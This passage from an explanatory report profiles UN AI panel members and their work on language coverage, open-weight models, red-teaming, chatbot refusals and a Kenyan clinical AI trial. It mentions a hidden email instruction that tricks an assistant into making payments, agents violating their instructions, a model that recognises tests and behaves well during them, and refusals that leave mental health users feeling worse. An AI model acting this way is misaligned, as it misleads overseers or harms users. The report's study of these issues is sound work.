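Exclusion is unfair because people who write in a neglected language get worse answers about their health or legal rights. It is also a safety problem because, as the Panel notes, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. One likely reason is that developers do most of their safety training and testing in English and a few other large languages. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as the Panel's example of an East African scam that uses local languages and mobile money, which a filter designed around American bank fraud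 might not recognise.

This is a strong argument for testing models in more languages, but a weaker one for having every region build its own. A model that writes fluent Burmese can also write more convincing scams in Burmese. Better coverage therefore reduces risk only if someone tests the safeguards in the same languages. A regional team is well placed to do that, and could test American and Chinese models as well as its own.

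### National capacity as a safeguard

Much of this work is based on the idea that a country is safer when it has its own AI expertise and infrastructure. The best argument for this starts with testing, because a government that can't examine a foreign model has to trust the developer's account of it. The Panel found that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, told Matsuo's committee in April that the state itself needs to be able to measure AI, field by field.

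Testing that finds a model unsafe is of little use to a hospital or tax office that has nothing to replace it with. In June, Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese AI company Sakana AI, made a similar point about supply. He argued that nobody gains much by cutting Japan off if it can switch between models from several countries and companies. He called this deterrence, and added that Japan doesn't need to build everything itself.

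National AI capacity can do little about some of the worst risks. If an American or Chinese developer lost control of a highly capable system, a good Japanese or Indonesian language model would not protect anyone. Programmes that start as a precaution can also lead to a race, in which more countries train powerful models and each is reluctant to slow down alone. Japan's AI minister told the June meeting that the government expected more than ¥100 trillion of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by the 2040 fiscal year. The safety argument mostly supports spending on testing, secure infrastructure and the ability to change suppliers, which costs much less than trying to catch up with the leading developers.

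Matsuo said in 2024 that Japan was "completely behind" in digital technology, and that the right strategy for the losing side was to keep making the best moves and wait for an opening. He sees capacity largely in terms of the national economy and its alliances. Teo's project serves a region of many countries and focuses on language. Song works on standards and industrial uses, and Wang's idea is about the supply of computing power. Ravindran's committee gave more attention to institutions that could detect harm under existing law.

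These priorities can conflict when money is short. A government that spends its budget on chips may have little left for testers who speak its minority languages.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The priorities meet in the question of whether developers should publish their models' weights, or trained parameters. The Panel compares four degrees of openness in its Preliminary Report:

| Type of model | What the developer publishes | Control for outsiders | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
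|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Greatest, but not yet sufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | Weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The whole process | Greatest | Almost none |

Publishing a model brings both benefit and danger because the developer can't take it back. A ministry can run the model on its own computers, keep sensitive data in the country and adapt the model to local needs without fear that a foreign company will withdraw it. But a criminal can also keep a copy and, with some further training, weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see this or step in. The Panel gives the example of offenders who train open models on child sexual abuse material.

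SEA-LION shows how much a regional project can gain from published model weights. AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but has since built versions on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models come from the cloud business that Wang founded. Without open weights, Teo's team would have to pay for much more of the training itself or ask foreign companies to support languages that bring in little revenue.

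Supporters of open models can point out that closed models are not safe either, as the Panel acknowledges in its table. They can also argue that a small model for translation or customer service adds little to what criminals can already download. Both points are persuasive for models like SEA-LION but get weaker as capabilities rise, because a developer who finds a dangerous ability after release can correct a closed model but not the downloaded copies of an open one. The Panel says it is important to close this safety gap as open models reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure.

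A sensible compromise would be to test each model before release, while the decision can still be reversed, and judge it by what it can do. Countries could then adapt open models that are somewhat behind the frontier, which are good enough for most language tasks. This would work less well for cyber defence, because a country whose attackers use the strongest models may need equally strong ones to find its own weaknesses first. It would then have to depend on closed models from abroad or accept the risks of releasing very capable open ones.

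Of the five, Teo has most clearly sided with open weights in practice, since he leads a project that publishes open models, though he would not necessarily support publishing a frontier model with dangerous abilities. Matsuo took no position on open weights in his remarks to the committee in April or June. Ravindran's part in India's guidelines doesn't establish his position, and Song's work on robot standards concerns a different problem. Wang left day-to-day work on the cloud business long before Qwen became a leading open-weight family, so Alibaba's choice to publish it can't be attributed to him. Fudan University's commentators, who do not include Song or Wang, think open models help developing countries build capacity but need stronger safeguards that institutions enforce.

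## Members who study AI in use

Hoda Heidari, Juho Kim, Tuka Alhanai and Bilal Mateen study what happens when people rely on AI. Their work supports the view that testing a model alone isn't enough, because harm also depends on the software around it and the people who use it. Heidari argues this directly, and Mateen is the senior author of a large clinical trial that tested an AI tool together with its users.

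### Heidari's criticism of red-teaming

Heidari is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where she co-led a university-wide Responsible AI Initiative until 2025, according to West Virginia University's *Hoda Heidari*. In February 2024 she helped organise a workshop to support guidelines on red-teaming from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Carnegie Mellon also lists her among the experts at a research centre it runs with NIST.

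In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. They might try to get a chatbot to reveal someone's private data or explain how to build a bomb. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security, and by 2023 it was central to US policy on AI safety.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), Heidari and four colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on models including GPT-4 and Claude, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what counts as success. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data. All six exercises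 found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend withholding a model, and outside testers usually cannot enforce it.

The researchers concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They were criticising how much people rely on the practice, which in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers could judge only what the companies had disclosed.

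Heidari supports using several other measures alongside red-teaming. The 2024 study recommends audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm and how. It also recommends that testers report what resources they used, whether they met their goals, what the developer fixed and what other tests the model went through. It says developers should consider a wider range of responses, including monitoring a model's inputs and outputs or not deploying it. At the workshop, Heidari said that red-teaming could not replace a comprehensive programme of risk management, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). She wanted testers to specify first whether they were examining a model in isolation or the broader system around it.

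In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), she and her colleagues argue for looking at the broader system. They point out that a chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part. Components that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, but the right controls can keep a system safe even when one of its components is not. For example, if a hidden instruction in an email can trick an AI assistant, the flaw matters little when the assistant can only draft replies, but a great deal when it can make payments.

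None of the 99 AI red-teaming papers they drew on reported an attack on ordinary software, and none of the 69 cybersecurity papers reported one on an AI component. They want AI and cybersecurity red teams to merge so that AI testers gain the established tools, rules and disclosure procedures of cybersecurity. But published papers may poorly reflect what companies do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes red-teaming as trying to imitate real attacks on complete systems.

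On loss of control, the 2025 paper says that misaligned AI systems, which act autonomously in ways their developers did not intend, "currently appear to pose very little risk" or misbehave only in artificial scenarios, though the concern may grow as agents become more capable. Heidari's current view could be quite different. She was one of seven authors, the statement is more than a year old, and in July 2026 the United Nations' Preliminary Report noted accumulating evidence of AI agents violating their instructions.

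### What tests with users can reveal

One of Heidari's 2026 studies, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), examines how refusals affect people who turn to a chatbot for mental health support. Developers train chatbots to refuse some sensitive requests as a safety measure, but refusals can themselves do harm. The usual test sends a single message and checks whether the model refused when it should have. The researchers instead surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 16 of them.

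Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. Participants also rated the psychological impact of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals' average was 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and the users' was 3.64. Both groups together rated the short-term impact (3.49) as worse than the long-term one (4.07). A refusal can therefore count as correct in a standard test and still make someone feel worse in the short term. The effect also depends on what the person expected, how the chatbot words the refusal and whether it suggests where else to find help.

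The sample is small, and most of the examples came from news reports and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so the ratings don't show how harmful refusals are on average. The study is better evidence that single-message tests miss something important.

Heidari has also examined whether buyers can rely on what AI companies disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on an analysis of 39 fact sheets on AI products for American local governments and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Each sheet has 23 open questions for the vendor, on matters such as training data and performance. Officials often wanted the answers to assess risk, while vendors often saw the sheets as marketing or a low-risk obligation. Many answers lacked the necessary detail. The researchers think that the sheets are useful for starting a conversation but that buyers also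 need empirical or third-party evaluation. Ressa similarly complains that nobody outside the AI companies verifies their safety thresholds.

### Mateen's trial in Kenya

According to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, Mateen trained as a physician and is the first chief AI officer of Seattle-based PATH. The United Nations credits him with leading more than $250 million of research and implementation in digital health and AI. He is also an honorary professor at the University of Birmingham.

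His trial took place in 16 primary care clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, treated the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an AI tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had used the AI with one patient couldn't realistically set aside its influence when treating the next.

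The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read what the officer typed into the patient's record and automatically offer advice on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could ignore. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

The odds ratios in the table are adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely with AI.

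| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospitalisation | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjusted and raw results probably differ because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group). The trial did not show on either measure that the AI helped patients recover, but it did show that officers with AI wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, at a cost of about four cents per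 patient.

The best evidence for testing AI together with its users comes from a smaller part of the trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought the officer's decision on whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. Testing GPT-4o alone would have shown that its advice was mostly good, but not how often officers failed to use it well.

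Mateen called the results "reassuring but also sobering" in a statement published by the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre. He said the technology appeared safe and improved aspects of clinical decisions, but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients was much harder. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the AI, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and doesn't establish that care with AI is as safe as care without it.

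PATH, Mateen's employer, sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation paid for it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. PATH promotes digital health, so the lack of a clear benefit for patients is, if anything, a reason to trust the result.

### Kim, Alhanai and the shared position

Kim directs KAIST's KIXLAB and holds a doctorate from MIT. In 2022, Kim gave a keynote on "Interaction-Centric AI" at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The phrase suggests that designers should start from how people and AI work together, which is consistent with the argument for testing them together.

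Alhanai researches robust machine learning at New York University Abu Dhabi. A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data, as they often do when a medical model moves to a new hospital. Her firm, Ghamut, provides AI development and professional services, so she may have a commercial interest in how organisations adopt AI. The UN's biographies of Kim and Alhanai mention no advisory posts in Korea or the Emirates, but each is only two or three sentences long, so the omission is very weak evidence that neither has held one.

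Of the four, Heidari says most clearly that testers should examine the whole system. Mateen makes a similar point about medicine when he says the hardest question is whether AI improves outcomes for patients. Kim's and Alhanai's positions are inferred from their fields of research, which are not evidence of their views on red-teaming or catastrophic risk.

### Whether field tests can catch rare failures

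Tests with real users often come after release, when people may already have been harmed, and they are bad at finding rare failures. The Kenyan trial illustrates the second problem. Mateen told Michigan Public that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care", and a trial would have needed about 139,000 people. The researchers decided not to extend theirs.

A trial of this size can miss rare harms. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,600, or roughly 600 in a million, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI group.

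Field tests are even less useful for detecting catastrophic risks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, ordinary use would probably reveal this only when someone tried to make one. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well throughout a small pilot.

These studies are also slow. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time GPT-4o was well behind the most advanced models. They describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. This delay is a version of the Panel's evidence dilemma.

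Routine records are faster and cover many more people, but they can mislead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when such data can support claims about how well a system works. For example, a hospital's log might show that doctors accepted most of an AI's suggestions without showing whether the suggestions were right.

Part of the reply to the objection is that what to test and when to test it are separate questions. A red team can attack a complete product in a laboratory before anyone buys it, and a developer can run a small supervised trial before a wide release. Panellists in a discussion that Heidari moderated at the 2024 workshop proposed field testing both before and after deployment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Our Approach*, from the research centre that lists her as an expert, puts the stages in a sensible order: tests of the model on existing data,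 then red-teaming, then field tests.

For rare failures, Sinha and colleagues recommend developing special test methods and adding several layers of protection, so that the system stays safe when the model fails. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for collecting reports from individual users after release. Such reports could cover far more people than any trial, though users would have to notice the harm and connect it to the AI.

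These replies are fairly convincing for limited, recurring harms such as bad medical advice. The most capable models still need to be tested for dangerous abilities before release, because user reports of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Sinha and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to find failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. But neither Heidari nor Mateen proposes replacing model tests with field tests, so the objection mainly applies to relying on field tests alone.

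### Related work by members from other UN groups

Four members whom the UN places outside the Asia-Pacific Group work on related problems. Qinghua Lu of Australia, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, is probably closest to this debate, since she specialises in AI engineering and responsible AI and contributes to national and international work on AI safety. Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt leads a laboratory at ETH Zürich that uses interactive visualisation to support human thinking. She told UN News (2026) that people need to understand the limits of AI models, and suggested watermarks to distinguish AI-generated content from human work. In the same interview, which the NE Herald reprinted as *Putting humans at the centre*, she said the Panel was looking at how to keep humans "central to decision-making". Lior Rokach of Israel, a professor at Ben-Gurion University, applies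 machine learning to cybersecurity and healthcare, where failures may come from attackers or from ordinary use. The connection is looser for Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye, a physicist who directs a centre at Middle East Technical University that measures and simulates radiation in space, partly with AI models. But engineers in her field also have to anticipate rare failures before launch, because they can seldom repair a satellite afterwards.
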